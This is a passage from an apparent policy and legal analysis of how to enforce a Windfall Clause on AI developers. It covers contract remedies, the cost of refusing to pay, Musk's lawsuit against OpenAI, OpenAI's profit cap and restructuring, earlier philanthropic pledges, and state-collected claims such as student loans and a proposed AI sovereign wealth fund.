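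A sale to a buyer who acted in good faith is harder to deal with, because a court will not order the developer to break its contract with that buyer. Bridge imagines a major shareholder who privately believes that one part of the developer has an 80% chance of producing a windfall. The shareholder pushes the developer to sell that part to another company in exchange for shares, which the developer then hands out to its own shareholders. To undo the sale, the distributor would have to prove how valuable the business was at the time and that both the developer and the buyer acted in bad faith. An English court can disregard a sham company that exists only to avoid an obligation, but a real buyer with its own shareholders would not count as one.

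The distributor might ask for an injunction before the sale, but it would have to learn of the sale in time, and a company can transfer software rights instantly. Otherwise it could only claim damages, and would again have to persuade a judge that the windfall was likely.

### Bridge's repairs

Bridge suggests that a panel of experts decide how likely a windfall was and what the distributor lost. Courts rarely overturn such decisions when the parties have agreed to accept them. However, a developer would try to appoint experts who doubted that AI would advance quickly. Experts also disagree so widely that the award could depend mostly on who was on the panel. The developer would also know more about its own systems than any panel member. Still, a panel seems better than a judge with no knowledge of AI, especially if each side chose one member and those two chose a third.

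He also proposes that the contract describe a windfall as a realistic possibility, so that the developer could not tell a court it was remote speculation. Bridge thinks a court would probably refuse to apply such a statement, because it could lead to billions of pounds in damages for a promise that might never have cost the developer anything. English courts strike out terms that impose a penalty out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interests.

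Signing a statement that a windfall is realistic would also weaken the directors' defence against shareholders. The directors defend the promise by saying that a windfall was unlikely when they signed, and the statement would give shareholders evidence that the promise was expensive. A higher probability in the contract lets the distributor recover more for an early breach but weakens the directors' defence further. This conflict matters mainly in the first three years, while shareholders can still sue.

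The fix most likely to work is for the developer to promise shares instead of money. English courts treat shares in a private company as unique because nobody can buy them on a market, so they are more willing to order the company to hand them over. A listed company would need to create a special class of shares with rights that investors could not buy elsewhere. In England, this normally requires three quarters of the shareholders' votes, so the company should obtain that approval when it signs the agreement. Bridge is unsure how unusual the shares would have to be. A promise of shares also wouldn't let the claimant recover a system that the company had already sold to an innocent buyer.

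He mentions a possible solution to that problem, though he had not explored it in detail. The contract could use a trust to give the distributor part-ownership of the AI system itself, so that the distributor's rights might survive a sale. The distributor would then have to prove which of the developer's many systems the trust covered. A trust over every system would avoid that difficulty, but few investors would want to finance a company on those terms.

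Bridge also suggests stating in the contract that specific performance is the main remedy. English courts do not let a contract decide this for them, but he thinks the term might influence a judge or discourage a developer from testing it. More broadly, he recommends that companies outside England avoid English law for the clause, and that English developers look for a more suitable law in another country. He could not say which country's law that would be because he did not complete his planned comparison of seven jurisdictions.

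### When refusing to pay is cheaper

Lawyers and economists call it efficient breach when breaking a contract costs less than keeping it. Suppose a developer owes the $488 billion from the 2060 example and thinks there is a 30% chance that a court would make it pay. The chance could be that low because the company disputes its profit figure, has split itself up, or hopes for help from its government. If it refuses to pay, its expected loss is 30% of the debt, or about $146 billion. Even with $2 billion in legal fees, refusing would bring an expected saving of about $340 billion.

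A company that refuses to pay could also lose customers, staff and political support. The last column of the table shows how large those losses and the legal fees would have to be in total before paying became cheaper.

| Chance that a court orders payment | Expected court award | Other losses needed to make paying cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $146 billion | $342 billion |
| 60% | $293 billion | $195 billion |
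| 90% | $439 billion | $49 billion |
| 99% | $483 billion | $5 billion |

In this example the company makes $5 trillion a year in profit, and $342 billion is about 7% of that. Losing its best researchers to a rival might cost it that much, but losing a few unhappy customers would not, particularly if they had no other supplier of equal quality.

Governments could do more damage. If refusing to pay added a one-in-seven chance that they would take half of the company's profits for a year, the expected cost would be $357 billion, slightly more than the cost of paying. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a company that acted on a similar fear. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth between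 $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money, though no contract required it to. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

The governor's answer shows that political pressure is an unreliable way to enforce a promise, because a government may have its own reasons to protect the company. The distributor would spend most of the money abroad, while the developer's home country could tax whatever the developer kept. Bridge raises the possibility that British ministers would press the competition authority to cancel the clause so that they could tax or nationalise the company themselves.

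The size of the payment also affects whether a developer would refuse to pay. A company whose profits have just reached 1% of GWP would owe $10.8 billion at current GWP. With the same 30% chance of losing in court, refusing would save it $7.6 billion on average, or 0.6% of its profits, which may not be worth a public scandal. A developer might therefore pay reliably for years and then refuse once the payments became large, so its early payments would be weak evidence that it would pay later.

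Delay can make refusing to pay profitable even for a company that is sure to lose in court. Suppose the case takes three years, the court adds simple interest of 5% a year, and the company meanwhile earns 10% a year on the money. After paying everything it owes, the company would still have gained about $88 billion. The contract could set a higher interest rate on late payments, as long as a court did not consider the rate a penalty.

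Many of these disputes would end in a settlement. If both sides believed that the distributor had a 30% chance of winning, the distributor might reasonably accept about $146 billion instead of going to trial. The public would still receive a large sum, but weak remedies would reduce what the developer paid even if no judge ruled against the distributor.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect that directors' duty to shareholders does not require them to refuse to pay, because a court that accepts the original promise as a reasonable decision should not then force the directors to break it. But being allowed to pay does not give the directors a financial reason to do so.

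### Who may sue, and until when

The distributor can sue the developer because it is a party to the contract, but members of the public generally could not. If the managers of a charitable distributor accepted a poor settlement or never went to court, usually only a state attorney general could sue them. O'Keefe and colleagues note that attorneys general have little incentive to do so, and point to the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's proposal that a charity's founding documents give an outside body the right to monitor its managers and sue them. The Windfall Clause could also let such a body sue the developer directly if the distributor did nothing.

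Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how difficult a case can be when it is unclear who can enforce a promise to benefit the public. Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes text messages in which Sam Altman, another founder, asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they needed to discuss governance because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Altman later wrote to him about a "pure play" non-profit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely. Musk left the board in February 2018 after the founders disagreed about money and control. OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019, and Microsoft later invested $13 billion.

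Musk filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024. He dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, leaving two claims against OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He accused them of breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had misused money given for a particular charitable purpose, and of unjust enrichment, meaning that they had unfairly profited from it. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

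Elon Musk asked for $150 billion and an order undoing OpenAI's for-profit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed, and said that any damages should go to OpenAI's non-profit arm (Axios, 2026, *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI*).

The parties spent much of the case arguing about whether there was any promise to enforce. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to immediately block OpenAI's conversion. Fortune (2025) reported that she saw the central unresolved question as whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. In a motion that October, OpenAI (2025) argued that there was no trust and that Musk had no standing to enforce one. A signed Windfall Clause with a named distributor would avoid most of this argument.

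The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. The American Bazaar reports cut-off dates of 5 August 2021 for the first claim, 5 August 2022 for the second and 14 November 2021 for the third.

The two sides disagreed about when the three years had started. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Musk argued they started with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said removed the limits on investors' profits. Until then, he said, the breach was incomplete, or at least he didn't know about it. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company had existed since 2019. Gonzalez Rogers had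 twice declined to dismiss the case on this ground before the trial because the answer depended on disputed facts.

The jury's finding was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, and dismissed all the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Neither she nor the jury decided whether a charitable trust had existed or whether OpenAI had breached it. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, replied that Musk had held the claims back to use against a competitor.

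Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US. Goldman reports that the judge suggested the appeal would be hard to win, because the timing was a question of fact and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. No decision on an appeal appears to have followed.

Musk's case is weak evidence about whether a court would enforce a Windfall Clause, because he had no signed agreement of that kind and the judge never reached the merits. It is much better evidence of the danger of waiting to sue. The three-year limit on shareholder challenges protects a promise, but a similar time limit can bar claims by the people who want the promise kept.

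This is a particular problem for a promise that may not fall due for decades. If a developer misses an annual payment, the distributor can probably sue within the usual period after that payment was due. But the period for suing over an earlier breach may run out before there is any windfall. Suppose a developer sells a forbidden system in 2028 and the buyer earns a fortune from it in 2035. A court might find the distributor's loss speculative in 2028, and by 2035 it would be too late to sue.

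Drafters can easily reduce this danger. Delaware lets parties to a contract involving at least $100,000 agree on a period of up to 20 years for bringing claims. In England, a claimant normally has six years to sue on an ordinary contract and twelve on a deed. The contract should also require the developer to notify the distributor of any sale or restructuring that might affect the payments, and the period for bringing claims should not start until the developer gives that notice. Musk and OpenAI argued for three weeks about what he knew and when, and a dated notice would have settled much of that dispute.

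### A developer too powerful for the courts

These remedies all assume that a court can make the developer obey. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a company with a windfall would be among the most powerful actors in the world. It might defeat every legal challenge or find an unforeseen loophole. It might also bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers.

They suggest choosing courts with broad jurisdiction and a record of enforcing their decisions, and making the developer pay the distributor's lawyers. The developer would have to pay these fees in advance, since a company that refuses to pay $488 billion might not pay them afterwards. It would also help to choose courts in countries where the developer has data centres or bank accounts, because a court can order the seizure of property within its own territory. The developer could move some of that property before it lost the case,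 but data centres are hard to move.

They also suggest giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the developer in court. This would matter a lot if the developer's best system could prepare a case better than any human lawyer. But the developer would know which systems it had and could keep the best one to itself. The distributor might then need a court order to get access, and would have to win it without that system's help.

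The clause would take some money from the company, and O'Keefe and colleagues think this would slightly reduce its power to resist. They admit that the clause could not fully prevent such abuses, and that whether the rule of law survives the development of transformative AI depends on far more than the wording of a contract.

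## What became of earlier promises to share profits

A developer that can rewrite its promise can avoid keeping it without defying a court. OpenAI promised in 2019 that a nonprofit would own everything the company earned above a limit. It removed the limit in 2025 with the approval of the nonprofit's board. Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure failed because he sued too late. No other AI developer has made and then replaced a promise so similar to the Windfall Clause.

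### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI set up its for-profit company in 2019 to raise billions of dollars for computing. It announced a cap on profits for both investors and employees (OpenAI, 2019). A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, or 100 times the investment, and any further return on that stake would go to the nonprofit.

Later investors negotiated their own caps. Microsoft was not part of the first round, as Fortune (2019) reported. By 2021 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was describing the cap as in "single digits", apparently for new investments, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*. Microsoft hoped to make $92 billion from about $13 billion, or roughly seven times its money, according to planning documents that emerged in Musk's case and were reported in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment*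 (2026), though this target may not have been its cap.

OpenAI's investors together could take at most C, the sum of each investment multiplied by its own cap. Later investments probably added far more to C than the first ones, even though the first had the well-known cap of 100 times. If the first investors had put in $100 million at 100 times, they could have taken up to $10 billion, while a later investor with $13 billion at seven times could have taken up to $91 billion. OpenAI never published the individual caps, so C is not public.

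The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake. Those who did could not vote on payouts or on other decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. However, OpenAI warned in the 2019 announcement that it might update its implementation "as the world changes", and it gave the public no say in an update.

In April 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was still saying that OpenAI would become a nonprofit again once it had paid its investors and employees, as Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023) records. The Economist's *Non-profit motives* (2023) reported that OpenAI had changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced or confirmed this change.

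A 20% annual rise would increase a cap of 100 times an investment's cost to 249 times after five years and 1,541 times after fifteen. It would also make investors much less likely to reach the cap. If an early investor's stake was worth ten times its cost in 2025 and then grew by 20% a year, it would be worth 154 times its cost by 2040, a tenth of the cap. The nonprofit would receive nothing from that stake, whereas under the original cap it would have received 54 times the stake's cost.

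### The stake and the warrant

In September 2024 reporters learned that Altman planned to end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The company abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, but it still intended to drop the profit cap. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* quotes Altman explaining that the cap had made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate.

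Investors had their own reasons to want OpenAI restructured. Obsolete writes that investors in the two previous funding rounds could reportedly demand $26.6 billion back if OpenAI did not free itself from the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI also risked losing a $20 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank if it did not restructure by the end of the year.

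On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares in a new company, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold 47%.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to get more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive more shares the further the price is above that level when the warrant expires. It promises "significant additional equity" but hasn't published the number of shares, so outsiders can't calculate what the warrant would pay.

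The company was worth $500 billion at the time of the deal. Suppose, for illustration, that the warrant lets the Foundation buy 10% of the shares at ten times their price then, for a total of $500 billion. If the price rises twentyfold, those shares will be worth $1 trillion, and the Foundation will gain $500 billion. If it rises ninefold, the Foundation will gain nothing. The Foundation would apparently also gain nothing if the price passed the set level in 2035 and fell back below it before 2040, whereas the Windfall Clause would have collected money in each of the good years.

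The Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring lists $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025, according to The New York Times, which obtained the filing and is quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Those rights are probably the warrant, since the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), describes the total as covering shares and warrants.

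The Foundation's percentage has fallen since then because OpenAI has sold new shares to other investors. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) valued the stake at more than $180 billion in February, when the company was worth $730 billion before new investment. OpenAI then raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Those figures imply a stake of 21% or 22% after the round, counting $35 billion that Amazon will pay only under certain conditions. In November OpenAI raised another $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). This hardly changed the percentage, and the stake is now worth roughly $270 billion, more than in February despite the smaller percentage.

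The share price has slightly more than doubled since the restructuring, so it would still have to rise almost fivefold to reach the warrant's level. The warrant's exact terms may become public before then. Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing in June, and Deutscher reports that it plans to list in 2027. American rules require a company to publish such a filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing its shares to investors, and the filing would normally include a large shareholder's warrant.

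### Whether the nonprofit lost by the exchange

Let V be everything the company ever pays its owners, in today's money. Under the profit cap, the nonprofit would have received V − C if V was larger than C, and nothing otherwise. It now receives 0.26V, ignoring the warrant and the later share sales. The two amounts are equal when V = C ÷ 0.74, and above that level the nonprofit receives less than it would have under the cap.

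The table assumes that C was $500 billion.

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the profit cap | Foundation's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | Nothing | $78 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation does better than before if OpenAI is a moderate success and much worse if it is a colossal one. The bottom row matters most for a promise to share a windfall. The warrant helps little there, because a company worth $5 trillion would only just have reached the tenfold level. At $10 trillion, the warrant in the earlier example would add $500 billion to a stake of $2.6 trillion, while the profit cap would have left the nonprofit $9.5 trillion.

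The reported 20% annual rise changes this comparison. After 15 years, a C of $500 billion would have grown to $7.7 trillion, and the nonprofit would be better off with its 26% unless OpenAI paid its owners more than $10.4 trillion. If The Economist's report is right, the unannounced change of 2023 may have cost the public more than the widely debated restructuring, and the nonprofit would have had much less left to give up by 2025.

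Critics think the nonprofit sold the best part of its claim for far too little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, estimates the loss at more than $250 billion. He cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that investors could have taken only about $272 billion under the old caps, though he thinks that estimate is somewhat low. If it is right, the nonprofit would be worse off under the deal once OpenAI paid its owners more than $368 billion, and the company was already worth well over that on the day of the deal. According to Transformer, Mowshowitz thinks a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the shares.

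In its defence, OpenAI says the old structure could not raise enough capital, so the nonprofit now has a smaller share of a much larger company. It also has its share sooner. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* of "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. Under the profit cap, the nonprofit would have received nothing from a given stake until the stake's owner had received the maximum, which might have taken decades.

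How much larger the company would have to become depends on how well it would have done under the old structure. If C is $500 billion and OpenAI would have paid its owners $1 trillion under that structure, the restructuring would have to raise the total to $1.9 trillion to leave the nonprofit as well off. If OpenAI would have paid $5 trillion, the total would have to be more than $17 trillion. But if the old structure would have left the company short of money and worth less than C, the nonprofit would have received nothing, so any stake is an improvement.

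OpenAI was right that investors wanted the caps gone, and the $122 billion it raised within six months shows how much money was available without them. But as Mowshowitz points out, OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the caps on investors who had already accepted them. The threat to reclaim $26.6 billion may explain why the nonprofit had to give those existing investors something, but it doesn't show that 26% was a fair price. OpenAI's case is reasonable if the company has ordinary success, but weak if it has the extreme success that the profit cap was meant to cover.

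### What the attorneys general secured

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, took part in the negotiation. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Jennings began her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise her. OpenAI first proposed to stop the nonprofit from overseeing the business, but changed its plan after Jennings and Bonta intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

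Jennings set several conditions for not objecting. The Foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop the company from releasing a model. The Foundation can also use OpenAI's models and research for its own work.

Bonta's office put similar terms into a signed agreement (California Attorney General, 2025). The Foundation keeps its power over the company's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell its main assets. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission or a weakening of its special shares. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San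 Francisco court will settle disputes.

These terms are far easier to enforce than the 2019 announcement, but they protect control much better than money. None of the agreement's 28 numbered paragraphs fixes the 26% stake, describes the warrant or stops the Foundation from selling its shares. Bonta's office relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially "fair or reasonable" for the nonprofit. The 21 days are only a warning period, so if the Foundation's board decided to give up its special shares, which the agreement allows, the attorney general would have that long to find a legal ground for stopping it.

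The Foundation's board is the weakest point of the arrangement. When the deal closed, every director of the Foundation also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and one more was due to leave the company's board within a year. The people who would have to enforce the Foundation's claim against the company therefore also run the company. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the consumer advocate Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. That is slightly unfair, since the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave, so the episode is weak evidence that the board could overrule the company.

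Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the original plan, argues that how OpenAI carries out the settlement may matter more than its wording, and lists five signs to watch. It also quotes Jennings's reminder that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom". Her successors may be less willing to sue, and nobody else has such a clear right to do so.

### What has reached the public

The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand. Six years of the profit cap had given it control of a very valuable company but almost no cash. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year. According to 凤凰网, it approved another $1 billion in grants over the past eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars.

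That $1 billion is about 0.4% of the stake's current value. The Foundation has also committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but Taylor's announcement set no deadline. A private foundation in the US must generally spend about 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. The Foundation has no such minimum because it still qualifies as a public charity, for reasons the tax scholar Ellen Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*

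Slow spending in the first year is not a sign of bad faith, because shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell in large amounts and a new charity can easily waste money it hands out in a hurry. Inside Philanthropy (2026) describes the Foundation as still getting established, with $50 million paid or promised through its community fund by June and another $50 million planned for later in the year. After a listing, the Foundation will be able to sell shares on the market, and small grants will be much harder to excuse.

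### Google's 1%

When Google went public in 2004, its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, told investors that they intended to give a foundation staff time and "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form". The company gave $90 million to a new Google Foundation the following year. In 2006 it set aside about $1 billion for a charitable arm, Google.org, which it kept inside the business so that Google.org could invest in companies as well as make grants.

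The founders stated an intention but set no date and named no charity that could sue, so nobody had a claim. The phrase "in some form" makes the promise almost impossible to check, because Google could count free advertising or its engineers' time at whatever value it chose. Google, now part of Alphabet, has given away a great deal, but it doesn't appear to publish figures that would show whether it has ever given the promised 1%. One percent of Alphabet's 2024 profits alone would be about $1 billion.

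Google was worth about $23 billion when it listed, so 1% of its shares would have cost $230 million. If an independent charity had received those shares and kept them, they would have been worth about $40 billion when Alphabet's value passed $4 trillion in January 2026.

### Pledges by founders and staff

In 2015, OpenAI's founders and early backers voluntarily pledged a combined $1 billion to the nonprofit. OpenAI says only about $130 million of it arrived, according to The Economist. Musk, who joined in the pledge, confirmed at the trial of his lawsuit that he gave $38 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The resulting shortage of funds was one of OpenAI's reasons for creating the for-profit company.

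Anthropic's founders have made a much larger personal promise. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all of the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. For a founder with 1% of a company worth $1 trillion, that would be $8 billion. Amodei's statement named no recipient and no date, and a charity can't sue on a pledge that doesn't identify it. The founders may be sincere, but until they transfer shares or sign something enforceable, the public is relying on them not to change their minds. Anthropic has not listed its shares yet, so most of the founders' wealth is still on paper, and it is too early to tell whether they will keep the pledge.

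Amodei added that Anthropic's employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had committed to match them. Some of these gifts could be much more secure than the founders' pledge. An employee who transfers shares to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which the donor recommends grants, can't take them back. The charity that runs the fund holds the shares regardless of what the employee or Anthropic later decides. However, the money can stay in the account for years before it reaches anyone in need.

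Founders Pledge, a charity based in London, asks entrepreneurs to sign a binding commitment to donate a chosen share of what they personally receive when they sell their businesses. By the charity's count, its members have pledged more than $10 billion and donated more than $1 billion. Many members have not sold anything yet, and many start-ups will never be worth much, so most of the gap is not evidence of broken promises. The design avoids several problems of a claim on profits. The amount due depends on a price that a buyer has paid, the founder has cash when the donation falls due, and the founder signs while the shares are still cheap.

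But these pledges bind people, not companies. If a developer earned a windfall and its founders kept their shares, a pledge that depends on a sale would pay nothing. Even if every founder of a leading developer gave away 80%, most of the profits would belong to outside investors who had made no pledge.

### What helped promises last

The promises differed most in who could change them and in what the claimant already held.

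| Promise | Who could change or abandon it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | OpenAI and its investors, subject to the attorneys general | Reportedly loosened in 2023, removed in 2025 |
| The nonprofit's control of OpenAI | The same parties | Survived after the attorneys general objected |
| The Foundation's 26% stake | The Foundation's board | Diluted by new shares, but worth about twice as much |
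| Google's 1% | Google | Large gifts, but no way to check the total |
| The $1 billion pledged to OpenAI | Each donor | About $130 million paid, by OpenAI's account |

The need for an outside party's consent made the clearest difference. OpenAI wanted to remove both the nonprofit's control and the limit on investors' returns. The attorneys general resisted the first change and accepted the second, so the nonprofit kept its control but lost its claim to returns above the limit. Investors, who could threaten to take their money back, got uncapped shares. A Windfall Clause should therefore require consent to any amendment from a body that the developer doesn't appoint, since a right to 21 days' notice would be a poor substitute.

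Transferring shares early also helps, because the claimant doesn't have to rely on the promisor to pay. The OpenAI Foundation can sell or borrow against its shares, and other shareholders can't cancel them just because they have become too valuable. But the nonprofit already owned, on paper, everything above the profit cap, and its board voted unanimously to exchange it. Property protects the public only if the people who hold it would refuse a bad offer. Giving the distributor shares early may achieve very little if its directors also sit on the developer's board.

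Publishing the terms would make a bad offer easier to recognise. The public knew about the cap of 100 times but not about the caps on later and larger investments, and it learned of the 20% annual rise from the press. Outsiders could not calculate what the nonprofit was giving up in 2025, and without the warrant's terms they cannot fully calculate what it received. A developer that signs a Windfall Clause could publish the formula, every amendment and each year's calculation at almost no cost. Fernando Tatis Jr. could not quietly raise the threshold at which he owed Big League Advance 10% of his earnings, because the company had a signed copy of the contract and a strong reason to check it.

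## Claims that the state can collect

Governments claim a share of graduates' income on a far larger scale than any ISA provider has. Australia has collected student loan repayments as a percentage of income since 1989, and England since 1998. Both collect through the tax system, so they rarely depend on graduates to send the money. A law could claim part of an AI developer's profits or shares in a similar way, without the developer having to sign a contract.

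### Student loans repaid through the tax system

In Australia, the government pays a student's contribution to the cost of her course and records it as a debt. The debt rises with prices or wages, whichever grow more slowly, and carries no other interest. Once she earns more than a threshold, her employer withholds repayments along with income tax, and the tax office corrects the total when she files her return. In the 2025–26 tax year the threshold was A$67,000, and graduates repaid 15% of any income between that and A$125,000, so someone earning A$80,000 repaid A$1,950. Repayments stop when she has cleared the debt.

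English graduates repay 9% of their income above a threshold, and employers also deduct these repayments from their pay. For people who started university between 2012 and mid-2023, the threshold in 2026–27 is £29,385, so a graduate on £35,000 repays about £505 a year. The government cancels whatever is left after 30 years, or after 40 years for those who started later.

Adverse selection does much less damage to state loan schemes than to private funds. A future surgeon repays at most her own debt with interest, so she has no reason to opt out to avoid covering her classmates' losses. Taxpayers cover those losses, and they cannot buy themselves out as Yale's wealthier graduates could. Australia's scheme also began by charging every domestic student. Students who paid upfront got a discount, but nobody could avoid the charge by refusing the loan. England's scheme is more exposed to adverse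 selection because its 2012 loans charged interest of up to three percentage points above inflation, which gave students with rich parents a reason to pay the fees upfront instead of borrowing.

Payroll collection removes most of the work that ISA servicers do. The employer knows the salary, reports it and deducts the money before the graduate can spend it. Some Australians kept their incomes just below the repayment threshold, but few could hide a salary altogether. Collecting from emigrants is still hard, as Friedman predicted in 1955. Australia has required them to report their worldwide income since 2017, but it cannot make a foreign employer withhold repayments.

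Even so, borrowers never repay much of the money. Before 2025 the Australian government expected to lose roughly 15% of what it lent. In 2021 the British government expected to lose about half of its new loans to English undergraduates, and officials forecast that only about a quarter of borrowers on the 2012 terms would repay in full. The stricter terms of 2023 raised the forecast share to more than half. Most of these losses are a subsidy that the governments chose to give low earners, so they are poor evidence of evasion.

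### Governments that change the terms

The government can change the terms of English student loans after students have borrowed, whereas an ISA investor can't raise a student's percentage after she signs. When ministers introduced the 2012 loans, they said that the repayment threshold of £21,000 would rise with average earnings from 2017. In 2015 they froze it until 2021, including for people who had already borrowed. After the 2017 election the government raised it to £25,000, which cut repayments by £360 a year for anyone earning more than the new threshold.

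Ministers froze the threshold again in April 2022, at £27,295 for three years. It would otherwise have risen to about £28,550, so everyone earning more than that repaid an extra £113 in the first year. In November 2025 the government announced another three-year freeze, at £29,385 from April 2027. If the threshold would otherwise have risen by 3% a year, most borrowers will repay about £245 more in the third year.

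Australia changed its student loan terms in borrowers' favour. Before the 2025 election, the Labor Party promised to cut all student debts by 20%, and Parliament passed the cut that July. The cut removed about A$16 billion from the debts of about three million people. The average debt of A$27,600 fell by A$5,520, but a graduate who had finished repaying that May got nothing. The same law raised the repayment threshold from about A$54,000 and stopped basing repayments on the whole salary, so a graduate on A$70,000 now repays A$450 a year instead of A$1,750.

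Governments also sell their claims. In December 2017 the British government sold student loans with a face value of £3.5 billion for £1.7 billion. The price was low partly because some borrowers would repay little, but the sale shows that a government may prefer cash now to income that later governments would collect.

A state can therefore collect more reliably than a private investor, but it is more likely to change how much it asks for. Australian debtors won their reduction because they were about a sixth of the electorate. AI companies have few votes, but they could use their money to seek a similar reduction, and a windfall would give them much more of it.

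### Half the shares of every large AI company

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that the independent senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026, would take shares instead of a yearly payment. It covers any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI, which includes data centres, AI chips, advanced robotics and the sale of models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Nvidia is clearly covered.

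Each company would have to issue enough new shares to give the US Treasury half of the total. To give a new owner a fraction f of the total, a company with N shares must issue N × f ÷ (1 − f) new ones. For half, it must issue N, which doubles the number of shares. A founder with 2% would then have 1%, and the company would keep all its cash. If a company handed over too few shares, the Treasury could claim 60% of the total, which would require 1.5N new shares.

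Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the public fund an equal number. This would protect the fund from the dilution that has reduced the OpenAI Foundation's percentage, but it would make raising money expensive. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion raises $100 billion. The fund owns half before and after, so its stake grows from $500 billion to $550 billion, and the other existing shareholders lose $50 billion. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, calls this a one-time tax, but it would recur for years for a developer that keeps raising capital.

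The bill would give a company with other businesses 90 days to separate them from its AI business. It would also bar any company with a non-AI business from holding an AI company, so Microsoft, which owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI, would apparently have to give up that stake within the same 90 days. So many forced separations and sales at once could lower the prices on which the fund's value depends.

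A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by leaders of Congress, with the Senate's approval, and no more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, sit on their boards or work for them for five years afterwards. These rules are much stricter than those for the OpenAI Foundation, most of whose directors also run the company.

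### Seven trillion dollars and a dividend

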